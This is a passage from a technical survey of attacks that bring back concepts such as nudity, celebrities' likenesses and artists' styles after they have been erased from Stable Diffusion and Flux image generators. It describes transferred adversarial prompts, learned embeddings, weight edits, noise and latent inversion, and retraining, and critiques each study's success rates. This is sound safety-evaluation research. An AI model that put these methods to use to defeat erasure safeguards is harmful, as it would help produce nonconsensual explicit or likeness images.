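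Zhang and colleagues varied the base model more systematically. They took the nudity prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk had found on an ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on models erased with Forget-Me-Not. The prompts succeeded 81.69% of the time on the model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 39.44% on the 2.0 model and 49.30% on the 2.1 model. P4D's prompts had similar success rates of 83.80%, 40.84% and 47.18%.

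Zhang and colleagues attribute the especially large drop on version 2.0 to its training data, from which the developers had filtered explicit images. A model trained on little nudity has less for a prompt to recover. But versions 2.0 and 2.1 also have a different text encoder from 1.4, so the same tokens give the denoiser different embeddings. For 2.1, the developers loosened the filter but kept the new encoder. The success rate rose by only about 10 points, which suggests the filter explains just part of the drop from 81.69%.

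Forget-Me-Not seems to have made little difference on version 2.1. About half of the transferred UnlearnDiffAtk prompts failed on the erased model, but they succeeded only 54.87% of the time on the unerased model too. The comparison is approximate because that percentage fits a set of 113 prompts, while the others fit the full 142.

The 81.69% on version 1.4 should also be compared with a baseline. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its Forget-Me-Not model produced nudity 56.0% of the time with no attack, compared with 0% to 10.4% for three other methods. That study used different prompts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Forget-Me-Not is clearly an easy target for a transferred attack.

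### An embedding that works on several erased models

Embeddings also tend to work best on the model they were learned on. Han and colleagues plotted embeddings learned on the original model and on models erased with four methods, and most formed separate clusters. If embeddings learned on the original model stay near the concept's name, where erasure is strongest, an embedding that works on many erased models should lie farther from the name, and nothing steers an ordinary search on the original model that far.

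The attack alternates search with erasure so that each search has to find a different embedding. The attacker learns an embedding on a copy of the original model, fine-tunes the copy until that embedding stops working, and then searches again. STEREO uses a similar cycle to protect a model, but the attacker here discards the fine-tuned copy and keeps the embeddings.

The most direct way to make an embedding stop working would be to change the weights so that its prediction error becomes as large as possible, but this badly damages the model. Han and colleagues instead train the model to treat a prompt containing the embedding, $c_*$, like a neutral prompt with no subject, $c_0$:

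$$\min_\theta \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_0, t)\rVert_2^2$$

The second prediction serves as a fixed target. The triangle inequality shows why this is enough:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_0, t)\rVert_2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_0, t)\rVert_2$$

The left side is the model's error with the learned embedding on a noisy picture of the concept, and the first term on the right is its error with the neutral prompt. Once training has made the last term small, the embedding's error can't be much smaller than the neutral prompt's. The embedding then barely helps the model draw the concept, and the next search has to find a different embedding.

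The table compares this attack with ordinary concept inversion on one of two erased models. It gives the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the concept.

| Concept | Where the attacker learned the embedding | UCE | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | Ablating Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Forget-Me-Not model | 1 | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Van Gogh's style | Ablating Concepts model | 26 | 3 | 1 | 44 |
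| Van Gogh's style | Original model, alternating | 38 | 34 | 54 | 55 |
| One celebrity | Forget-Me-Not model | 0 | 5 | 56 | 47 |
| One celebrity | Ablating Concepts model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| One celebrity | Original model, alternating | 39 | 32 | 81 | 70 |

Ordinary concept inversion transferred as unevenly as P4D. Embeddings from the Forget-Me-Not model worked well on the Ablating Concepts model, but the reverse almost never worked. In the plot, embeddings from the Ablating Concepts model overlapped heavily with those from the original model. They may therefore lie close enough to the concept's name for most other erasure methods to block them.

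The alternating attack worked on all four models for both concepts. For five other celebrities, its average success rate ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the erasure method. Prompts with their names averaged at most 1.3%. Individual results varied from 23% to 99%. On the original model, the attack averaged 91% for the same people.

Han and colleagues contrast these results with those of UnlearnDiffAtk, which recovered neither Van Gogh's style nor the first celebrity on any of the four models. However, UnlearnDiffAtk failed to recover the style even on the ESD model used for its search, where Zhang and colleagues had reached 32%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that text prompts transfer worse than embeddings. The alternating attack also needs a service that accepts embeddings, and an attacker has to try its candidates on the target to learn which ones work. Because the search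 used pictures of the concept, it is also unclear how much of the recovered concept came from the embeddings rather than the erased model.

### Flux and other newer generators

Flux differs more from Stable Diffusion 1.4 than Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 do. Its denoiser is a transformer that processes text and image features together, without separate cross-attention layers, and Flux relies mainly on the T5 text encoder. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these differences limit how well older erasure methods work on Flux, and introduces a method for Flux-type models.

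Jiang makes the same argument about attacks. Ring-A-Bell's concept vector for nudity lies near related words in CLIP, but near unrelated ones such as "leader" and "discipline" in T5. Jiang adds that a T5 prompt embedding has up to 18 times as many numbers as a CLIP one, and that a gradient search takes more than 20 minutes per prompt on Flux. Slow searches are hardly new, though, since UnlearnDiffAtk took 26 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a different graphics processor.

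Erasure on Flux seems to work by reducing the image's attention to the concept's tokens, as all the methods Jiang examined did. Jiang's own attack, ReFlux, trains small additions to the model's weights to raise that attention again. Simply maximizing the attention fails because attention weights must add up to 1. The target token's share can approach 1 but never reach it, so the optimizer keeps raising the underlying scores until the images break down. ReFlux therefore adds penalties that limit the attention values and keep them spread out.

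It also trains the model's predicted velocity $v$, Flux's equivalent of predicted noise, toward

$$v_\theta(x_t, t) + \eta\left[v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the concept's name, $\theta$ is the weights before the attack, and $\eta$ is 3. The expression is ESD's training target with the minus sign changed to a plus, so it amplifies any effect the name still has. A third term keeps the rest of the image stable.

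ReFlux is thus a form of fine-tuning and doesn't produce a recovery prompt. It changes the model's weights, which Pham and colleagues don't allow an attacker to do in concept inversion. Its additions take up 3.57 megabytes, more than 2,000 times the size of a learned vector for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but an attacker has to train them only once per concept.

Jiang tested the attacks on 109 nudity prompts. The table gives the success rates in percent for the original Flux model and four erased versions. ConceptPrune, one of the erasure methods, switches off neurons linked to the concept.

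| Model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.04 | 40.36 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ESD ($\eta = 1$) | 21.10 | 11.01 | 76.14 | 86.24 |
| EraseAnything | 29.35 | 29.35 | 82.57 | 88.99 |
| MACE | 30.27 | 32.11 | 79.81 | 85.32 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09 | 11.92 | 64.22 | 72.47 |

Ring-A-Bell did about as badly as Jiang's explanation predicts. But UnlearnDiffAtk came within about 10 points of ReFlux on every erased model in the table, so these figures don't support the general claim that older attacks fail on Flux. UnlearnDiffAtk's figures may be unreliable, though, because Jiang reports in the paper's supplement that it often produced distorted images on Flux, which NudeNet still flagged as nudity.

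Both attacks also raised the original model's nudity rate from 44% to 100%, so they made nudity more likely in general, not only in erased models. But ReFlux also weakened the erasure, since ESD's rate rose from 48% to 86% of the original model's.

Success rates were much lower for Van Gogh's style. When his style had to be the classifier's first choice, ReFlux succeeded 4% of the time against ESD, 10% against EraseAnything and 20% against Ablating Concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk scored 2%, 8% and 24%. The erasure may have been more thorough for style, or Flux may imitate Van Gogh less recognizably even before erasure. The unerased model's score with the same classifier would help decide between these explanations.

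Prompts can also become much less effective on a model more closely related to Stable Diffusion. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They note that such prompts transfer poorly between generators. With four steps, the prompts produced a church in 44.32% of images on the unerased model, 45.45% after ESD and 15.91% after the paper's own erasure method. Even the unerased model produced Van Gogh's style in only 14.14% of images.

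The transferred prompts did much worse than a direct request. In the paper's test with ordinary prompts, the unerased model drew a recognizable church 99.2% of the time and the ESD model 96.4%, so ESD had barely worked. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of denoising steps, since ESD depends on making changes across many of them. An evaluator who used only the transferred prompts would have found churches in fewer than half of the ESD model's images and might have concluded that the erasure had partly worked.

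## Recovering concepts through images, noise and latents

Most erasure methods change how the denoiser responds to certain text, so an attacker can leave the text unchanged and alter the denoiser's other main input, the noisy latent. Image-editing tools routinely set this latent by converting a user's photograph into one, which the model then modifies.

A latent can carry far more of a concept than a prompt can. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent holds 16,384 numbers, while a learned token holds 768. When the attacker supplies more of the picture, the model has to add less, so a successful attack is weaker evidence that the model retained the concept after erasure.

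### Changing only the seed

Random initial noise contains nothing of the concept, but changing the noise can still bring the concept back. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested 200 nudity prompts with one fixed seed each, set aside those that produced nudity, and reran the rest, which had all looked safe, with 20 new seeds. Nudity appeared in 7% of the new images for ESD, 12% for Receler, 25% for UCE and 55% for Forget-Me-Not.

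A single clean image is weak evidence that a concept has been erased. The original model, which had no erasure, still produced clean images for 31 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed. With new seeds, those 31 prompts produced nudity 70% of the time.

The wording of the prompt still matters more than the seed. The paper's totals imply that prompts which failed on ESD with the fixed seed failed again in roughly half of the new images, about seven times as often as prompts that had passed.

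*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* attributes the re-emergence of erased concepts to how erasure methods train. These methods draw the initial noise at random, and many draws don't produce the concept, so much of a short training run teaches the model little. The paper's remedy is to draw 20 starting points, score the resulting images with a classifier, and train on the four that show the concept most strongly. This reduced the re-emergence rate from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 12% to 6% for Receler. Because the training loss was the same, the improvement supports the explanation. The new sampling made no consistent difference to removal on ten objects prompted by name, where the standard versions already scored 1.2% or less.

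A random seed carries no information about the concept, so a concept that returns this way must come from the model and the ordinary prompt. This test therefore gives the cleanest evidence of retained knowledge in this section. But it can detect only fairly frequent failures, because a concept that the model retains but almost always suppresses is unlikely to appear in 20 tries.

### Adding noise at every step

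Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested erased models with several inputs other than text. One of their probes keeps the ordinary prompt and adds fresh noise throughout generation. A common sampler, DDIM, computes each new latent as

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

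Here $\hat{z}_0$ is the model's current estimate of the finished latent, and $a_{t-1}$ is a fixed number that rises toward 1 as the picture gets cleaner. The last term adds fresh random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount set by $\sigma_t$. Usually $\sigma_t$ is zero, and the initial noise and the prompt then determine the whole image. The probe turns the random term on and strengthens it by a factor $\eta$ between 1 and 1.85:

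$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{\left|1-a_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) + \eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The absolute value keeps the square root defined when $\eta$ is large. In the ordinary step, the squares of the two noise coefficients add up to $1-a_{t-1}$, the amount of noise the denoiser is trained to handle at the next step. In the probe, they add up to $1-a_{t-1}+\eta(\eta-1)\sigma_t^2$ as long as the expression inside the absolute value is positive. The latent is therefore noisier than the denoiser is trained to handle whenever $\eta$ exceeds 1. Lu and colleagues reason that the extra noise can push generation off the path set by erasure. When $\eta$ exceeded 1.85, the images became too noisy.

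For each prompt, they generated 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept's name. A classifier recognized the concept in 27.7% of the selected images for ESD-u and 30.7% for ESD-x, compared with 1.0% and 3.6% when the prompt was just the concept's name.

Much of this gain could come from the number of tries. If each image has a 1.0% chance of success, 24 independent images have a 21% chance of including at least one success. At 3.6% per image, that chance rises to 59%, well above what the probe achieved. These are rough upper estimates, because CLIP won't always pick the right image and the 24 tries may not be independent. A fair baseline would be the best of 24 ordinary images, chosen in the same way. Lu and colleagues compare the probe with DDIM at a standard level of random noise, which scored 13.8% for ESD-u and 20.6% for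 ESD-x. Some randomness during generation evidently helps, but it is hard to tell how much the unusually strong noise adds.

Lu and colleagues show a case in which the noise probe recovered churches after both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed. Their preprint reports this for models such as STEREO and one trained by gradient ascent, which directly worsens the model's fit to pictures of the concept, but their project page lists UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u instead. The probe's average success rate was only 1.1% for STEREO and 2.7% for gradient ascent, so a recovered church from either would be a rare exception. In both accounts, the evidence is a set of sample images, not a success rate. It still shows that an evaluator can't conclude from failed text attacks that all other attacks will fail. On average, textual inversion was much stronger than the noise probe against ESD-x, with a 65.9%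 success rate.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives an erased concept a nonzero probability of returning. The proof assumes that the model still holds traces of the concept, so it can't be evidence that those traces exist. The guarantee is also very weak, since the probability could be far too small to matter however many images someone might generate.

### Steering with a classifier

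A further probe supplies information about the concept while the image is forming. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate the probability that a latent contains, say, a church. At each step, they calculate how to change the latent so that the classifier becomes more confident:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}_{\text{church}}(z_t)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{church}}$ is low when the classifier assigns a high probability to "church", $s$ sets the guidance strength, and $\sigma_t$ scales the guidance to the current noise level. Lu and colleagues report that this method recovered concepts even in models that had resisted their other probes.

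However, the classifier was trained on examples of the concept and repeatedly corrects the latent. As with learned embeddings, some of the concept may therefore come from outside the generator. Only the same test on a generator trained without images of churches would show how much.

### Finishing a picture

In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the image from the partly denoised latent. These early steps largely settle the layout, so the erased model may receive the rough shape of a church without any of the detail.

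In the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues covered the center of a finished picture with a white square and asked the concept-erased model to fill it in. The 225-by-225-pixel square hid about 19% of the 512-by-512 picture, leaving the rest as context for the model.

The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognized the erased concept.

| Model | Name only | Original ran 5 steps | Original ran 10 steps | Center filled in |
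|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 |

Running five denoising steps with the original model before handing the latent to ESD-x raised the erased concept's recovery rate about tenfold. STEREO resisted a latent from step 5 but did much worse with one from step 10, so its apparent robustness depends on how much of the picture the latent already contains.

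The model trained by gradient ascent almost never completed the churches, so the latents didn't contain finished ones, and the other models must have contributed something themselves. But general damage to the gradient ascent model may partly explain its low scores, since the classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

The inpainting column is much less informative because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the 81% that the model did not draw. Lu and colleagues observed that STEREO and gradient ascent filled in little or nothing meaningful, yet both scored above 60%. Scoring a picture with the white square left in place would show how much the visible part contributes to these scores.

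They also used CLIP to compare the filled-in area alone with the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. This is a better measure, but it doesn't settle whether the model has kept the concept. In one example, a model edited with a task vector filled in a recognizable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although textual inversion had recovered erased concepts from such models only 6.2% of the time. The visible part of the painting already shows the colors and brushwork, and a model that is good at continuing textures could extend them into the gap even if it can no longer produce Van Gogh's style unaided.

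### Turning a whole image back into noise

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, give the erased model a complete picture of the concept and look for the initial noise that would produce it. The basic technique, DDIM inversion, runs the sampler backward. It encodes a picture of a church as a latent and repeatedly moves that latent toward noise:

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\frac{a_{t+1}}{a_t}}\left(z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right) + \sqrt{1-a_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

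After 50 steps it produces $z_T$, a candidate for the initial noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a version that refines each step several times. They then generated an image from $z_T$ in the usual way and compared it with the original picture.

They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. Each model reconstructed the pictures closely, averaging about 25 decibels or more on PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel similarity where higher is better. Churches and Van Gogh's style scored somewhat lower than parachutes because bricks and brushstrokes are harder to reproduce than open sky.

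#### How likely is the noise?

A good reconstruction would matter little if it needed noise that the generator would never draw. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore calculated how likely each $z_T$ is under the normal distribution that supplies the initial noise. For a latent with $d = 16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\text{NLL}(z_T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi)$$

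Lower values mean more likely noise. Ordinary random draws average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91.

They then compared pictures of the erased concept, $E$, with a reference set of ordinary photographs, $R$. If $L_E$, $L_R$ and $L_N$ are the distributions of this score for the two sets of pictures and for truly random noise, the relative distance is

$$d(E,R) = \frac{\text{EMD}(L_E, L_N)}{\text{EMD}(L_R, L_N)}$$

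The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. A value of 1 means that pictures of the erased concept need noise no more unusual than ordinary photographs do. Successful erasure should give a high value. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate good separation with an invented case that has a value of 43.02. The highest value they measured was 2.49, for ESD with parachutes, and many erased models scored about the same as the original model. They conclude that the models hadn't forgotten the concepts.

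The measure has two weaknesses. One is that the likelihood depends only on the length of $z_T$, the first term in the formula. A latent with the faint outline of a church can have the same length as pure static and so count as equally likely, although a random number generator would almost never produce it.

The other is that the ratio can stay near 1 even if erasure damages the model so that every picture needs unusual noise, because its numerator and denominator both grow. The likelihoods themselves therefore need to be reported alongside the ratio.

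#### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also tested whether one picture could come from several latents. They chose five target pictures per concept and paired each with at least ten unrelated photographs. They started from the latent of an unrelated photograph, adjusted it over 3,000 steps until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and then inverted the result to noise.

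Each starting photograph led to a different initial noise latent that reproduced nearly the same picture. In their examples from ESD models, the average cosine distance between these latents was 0.58 for a Van Gogh picture and 0.69 for a tench. (A distance of 0 means two latents point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles.) Reconstruction quality was lower than for a single latent. They suggest that the number of such latents may make complete erasure intractable.

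At least some of this variety may come from the decoder, which erasure doesn't change. The search began by finding different latents that the decoder turns into the same picture, and inversion may have carried those differences back to the initial noise. The experiment shows that blocking one latent wouldn't block the picture, but not that the denoiser holds many separate memories of it.

#### Reconstructing a scrambled church

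To test whether inversion is too powerful, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and used a model with churches erased to reconstruct the shuffled picture. They then put the reconstruction's patches back in order. CLIP's similarity score for "church" was only 10% lower than for the original picture, although an image classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

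No one trained the model to draw scrambled churches, and no erasure method tries to remove them. The model still reproduced enough of the meaningless picture for CLIP to detect a church in it afterward. Much of the information must have come from the picture itself, through the latent.

However, the reconstruction was poor, with a PSNR of only 15 decibels. Its latent had a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. The first value is about seven standard deviations above the average for ordinary random noise, and the second is about two below it. The test can therefore distinguish a natural picture from a scrambled one, but it can't show whether the model handled the intact church well because it retained the concept of a church or because it could still generate walls, windows and sky.

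Neither a faithful reconstruction nor a low relative distance is enough to establish memory. Suppose a denoiser always predicts zero noise and so contains no information about any picture. Each inversion step would shrink the latent by a fixed factor, and generation would enlarge it by the same factor, giving a perfect reconstruction. The relative distance would also be close to 1, because churches and ordinary photographs would shrink to similarly unusual latents. Only the likelihoods themselves would reveal the problem. The tested model was very different from this one, since its church latent had a fairly normal likelihood.

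The random-network test in *TINA+* showed the same danger in practice. Inverting pictures of churches on a working generator trained without any church images would be a more informative control.

### Comparing prompts, embeddings and latents

*M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark by Weng and colleagues, compares the routes on the same ten object classes. For latent inversion, they turned the original model's images into initial noise with DDIM inversion, using either the erased model or the original. They then used the erased model to generate images from this noise, with an empty prompt, a general word or the name of the erased class.

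The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the erased object.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent from the erased model, name in the prompt | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
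| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from the original model, name in the prompt | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler resisted Ring-A-Bell, but it had almost no protection against a latent inverted on the erased model itself.

The empty prompt worked best because it leaves guidance nothing to amplify, so generation closely retraces the inversion. Adding the object's name usually made recovery less likely, because the name activates the change that erasure made. With latents from the original model, adding the name cut the recovery rate for Receler from 79.0% to 28.0%.

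UCE's 95.2% is also unsurprising, since its edits to the cross-attention matrices have little effect when the prompt is empty. The result is close to what the original model would generate from its own latent.

Weng and colleagues also inverted the pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used the latents on erased versions of 1.4. With an empty prompt, the rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. They suggest that a latent from a different model falls outside the region that erasure training covered. This would explain why the rates for ESD and Receler were higher than with latents from the original 1.4 model, but UCE's rate was lower.

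They acknowledge that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". Their proposed defense, IRECE, uses attention maps early in generation to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the erased object, then replaces that part with fresh noise. For latents from the erased model with an empty prompt, this lowered the detection rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The weights were the same with and without the defense, so much of the earlier success had depended on what that part of the latent contained.

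This makes the benchmark's highest rates poor evidence that the models retain the concepts of airplanes or frogs, but better evidence about image editing. If a developer erases a concept to stop users from editing pictures of it, and the tool still reproduces an uploaded picture faithfully, the erasure has failed for that purpose, whether or not the model could have generated the picture without the upload.

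### Retraining on a few recovered images

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) uses inversion as a first step toward changing the model. Its method, MemoRa, inverts a few pictures of the erased concept on the erased model and blends the resulting latents to create more examples. It then trains a LoRA adapter on them for about 15 minutes, after which the model generates the concept from ordinary prompts again.

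They measure success as the share of the lost ability that returns:

$$\text{KRS} = \frac{\text{score after MemoRa} - \text{score after erasure}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after erasure}}$$

A knowledge recovery score (KRS) of 100% means the concept appears as often as it did before erasure. For ESD, the scores were 72.1% for churches, 80.9% for parachutes and 49.0% for garbage trucks. For ScissorHands, they were 2%, 0% and 0%.

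Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so Polowczyk and colleagues tried to test whether their adapter recovered the erased concept or taught it again. They restored nudity using pictures of only one sex. Nudity detections for the other sex also rose, to roughly the original model's level, so the adapter had done more than memorize its training pictures. But models often generalize from a few examples to related ones, so this result doesn't show that the model recalled the erased concept.

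They take fast recovery as a sign of short-term forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but loses access to it, and slow recovery as a sign of long-term forgetting, in which other content has replaced it. AdvUnlearn shows that speed is an unreliable guide to whether the knowledge is gone. It scored only 18.0% for churches and 4.1% for parachutes, and Polowczyk and colleagues class it as long-term forgetting for nudity. Yet it leaves the original denoiser unchanged, so only the connection from words to pictures was missing, and MemoRa struggled to restore it.

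## Why nudity, styles, people and objects come back at different rates

Concept erasure papers mostly test four kinds of concept: nudity or other unsafe content, artists' styles, objects and people's likenesses. Some kinds seem to come back much more easily than others. But papers differ in their models, prompts and ways of counting successful recoveries, so the best evidence comes from studies that test several kinds together. Even these studies seldom measure every kind on the same scale. For example, *TEA* scores styles by the visual distance between images, celebrities by a face detector's accuracy and explicit content by attack success rates.

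### Concept inversion on four kinds of concept

Pham and colleagues tested all four kinds of concept with concept inversion, which learns an embedding from example images. The table shows their results averaged over seven erasure methods.

| Concept | Score | Original model | Erased, before the attack | Erased, with the learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | Images a classifier recognized (%) | 77.9 | 9.89 | 57.94 |
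| Two celebrities | Images a face detector recognized (%) | 90.9 | 8.15 | 67.13 |
| Styles | Human rating from 1 to 5 | Below 3.7 | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Nudity | Exposed body parts detected in 4,703 images | 99.75 | 26.2 | 170.93 |

The reported recovery rate is nine points higher for celebrities than for objects, but most of that gap disappears after two adjustments. The paper's results for the separate methods average 65.6% for celebrities, not the 67.13% given in its text. The object average rises to 63.7% without cassette players, which even the original model rarely drew recognizably. The searches for celebrities also ran for five times as many steps as those for objects. Among the other nine objects, averages ranged from 42.4% for chain saws to 89.4% for parachutes, so the choice of object mattered far more than whether the target was an object or a person.

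The style score can't be converted into a success rate. Fifty people rated their confidence that an image matched the style of five reference pictures, and an average of 3.7 could come from a mix of excellent and failed imitations or from a moderate resemblance in every image. But the learned embeddings scored higher than the original model's imitations, which suggests they brought back most of the style.

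The attack raised the nudity count 71% above the original model's. This doesn't show that nudity is the easiest concept to recover, because Pham and colleagues put the learned placeholder in front of every I2P prompt. Most of those prompts don't produce nudity on the original model, so far more prompts called for nudity in the attack than in the baseline. The count's unit is also unclear, but 99.75 is probably an average per type of body part rather than a total, because the original model produced 382 images with exposed body parts.

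### The same gaps with and without an attack

Moon and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. Their benchmark covers ten celebrities, ten styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content, with about 10,000 ordinary prompts for each concept. They also made 1,000 prompts per concept with Ring-A-Bell, which searches for text close to the concept in CLIP's embedding space. The table gives the percentage of images that contain the concept. The figures for erased models are averages over seven erasure methods.

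| Concept | Original, ordinary prompts | Erased, ordinary prompts | Original, Ring-A-Bell | Erased, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 | 1.9 | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Characters | 68.3 | 14.3 | 39.3 | 8.5 |
| Styles | 63.8 | 21.7 | 33.9 | 12.1 |
| Unsafe content | 64.7 | 38.1 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The original model produced all four kinds of concept at similar rates with ordinary prompts, so differences in the original rates are unlikely to explain the large gaps after erasure. Adversarial prompts recovered celebrities at most 5% of the time against any erasure method, but recovered unsafe content in 36% to 78% of images.

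The attack itself explains little of this gap, because the seven methods had already erased the kinds of concept to different degrees. For celebrities, characters and styles, Ring-A-Bell did worse than ordinary prompts. Dividing the erased models' average by the original model's rate with the same prompts gives 34% for styles without the attack and 36% with it, 3% and 4% for celebrities, and 59% and 64% for unsafe content.

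Some of the difference could still come from the detectors. A specialized face detector checked for celebrities, a vision-language model checked for styles and characters, and Q16, which often gives false positives, checked for unsafe content.

### Objects and nudity under RECORD

*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses the same classifier for every concept. The table shows the percentage of 500 images that contained the concept, first for a prompt that asked for it and then for 64-token prompts found by RECORD, the search that replaces one token at a time.

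| Method | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.2 → 75.2 | 6.2 → 38.8 | 0.8 → 44.6 | 49.2 → 70.6 |
| EraseDiff | 2.0 → 61.2 | 20.4 → 40.8 | 3.8 → 15.4 | 7.0 → 2.4 |
| SalUn | 4.4 → 71.4 | 9.0 → 58.0 | 1.2 → 48.8 | 1.8 → 9.0 |
| SPM | 84.6 → 92.2 | 28.4 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 60.4 | 49.6 → 69.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.6 → 57.0 | 0.2 → 50.0 | 0.2 → 35.6 | 38.4 → 39.2 |
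| ScissorHands | 1.0 → 8.6 | 9.2 → 1.0 | 2.2 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 21.2 |

(The paper's tables disagree about which of EraseDiff and SalUn scored 2.0% for churches before the attack and which scored 4.4%.)

For several combinations of concept and erasure method, RECORD did no better than a direct request, and it did clearly worse for nudity on EraseDiff and garbage trucks on ScissorHands. RECORD starts from random tokens, so a failed search can end with a prompt less effective than the concept's name. The drop from 2.2% to 2.0% for parachutes on ScissorHands is a difference of one image. AdvUnlearn's nudity rate hardly changed with 64 tokens but reached 51.6% with 32, so the 64-token search had missed better prompts.

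Churches came back most often on every model except the ScissorHands model, where nudity came back most often. But the order of the concepts depends heavily on the attack. On SalUn models, RECORD, a text search, recovered nudity in 9.0% of images and churches in 71.4%, while attacks that optimized the prompt embedding recovered both more than 99% of the time. An evaluator who ran only RECORD would conclude that SalUn erases nudity much better than churches.

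The order of the objects also changes between studies. On ESD models, concept inversion recovered parachutes slightly more often than churches, whereas RECORD recovered churches far more often. The original model's scores followed the same pattern, with parachutes ahead in Pham and colleagues' tests and churches ahead in the RECORD tests, so the classifier and the wording of the prompts probably account for part of the reversal. They can't easily account for all of it, because churches led by about 31 points when RECORD attacked ESD models and by only 15 on the original model.

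Results for nudity and objects aren't directly comparable, even when they come from the same classifier. The classifier here uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to find the label that best helps predict the noise in an image. It chose among 50 labels for objects and styles but only four for nudity, plus an empty label in each case, so a random guess would be right about one time in 51 for a church and one time in five for nudity. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had also filtered explicit images from its training data, so it may classify them poorly.

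### How the judge changes the order

A detector's strictness can greatly affect the measured success rate, as the UnlearnDiffAtk paper's results for Van Gogh's style show. On an ESD model, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack raised the success rate from 2% to 32% when the classifier had to rank his style first, and from 16% to 76% when it only had to rank it in the top three. With the same model and images, the looser rule doubled the attack's gain from 30 percentage points to 60.

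Under the same attack, success rates for objects on ESD models ranged from 24% for garbage trucks to 60% for churches. The rate for Van Gogh's style falls in the lower half of that range if only the style classifier's first choice counts, but is higher than the rate for any object if its top three choices count. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the object classifier had to choose from 1,000 categories and only its first choice counted.

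Zhang and colleagues consider the first-choice rule too restrictive for style, but the looser rule makes some erasures look weak before any attack. For Ablating Concepts, it raises the no-attack rate from 12% to 52%. Some of the extra images may only resemble the work of another painter whose style the classifier scores as similar to Van Gogh's.

*VisualErase* shows the same effect for nudity. It reports the same attacks on one style, one celebrity and nudity, and scores nudity with both NudeNet and its own stricter judge. The table gives success rates for ESD in percent, with the original model's rates in parentheses. TINA+ searches for initial noise instead of text.

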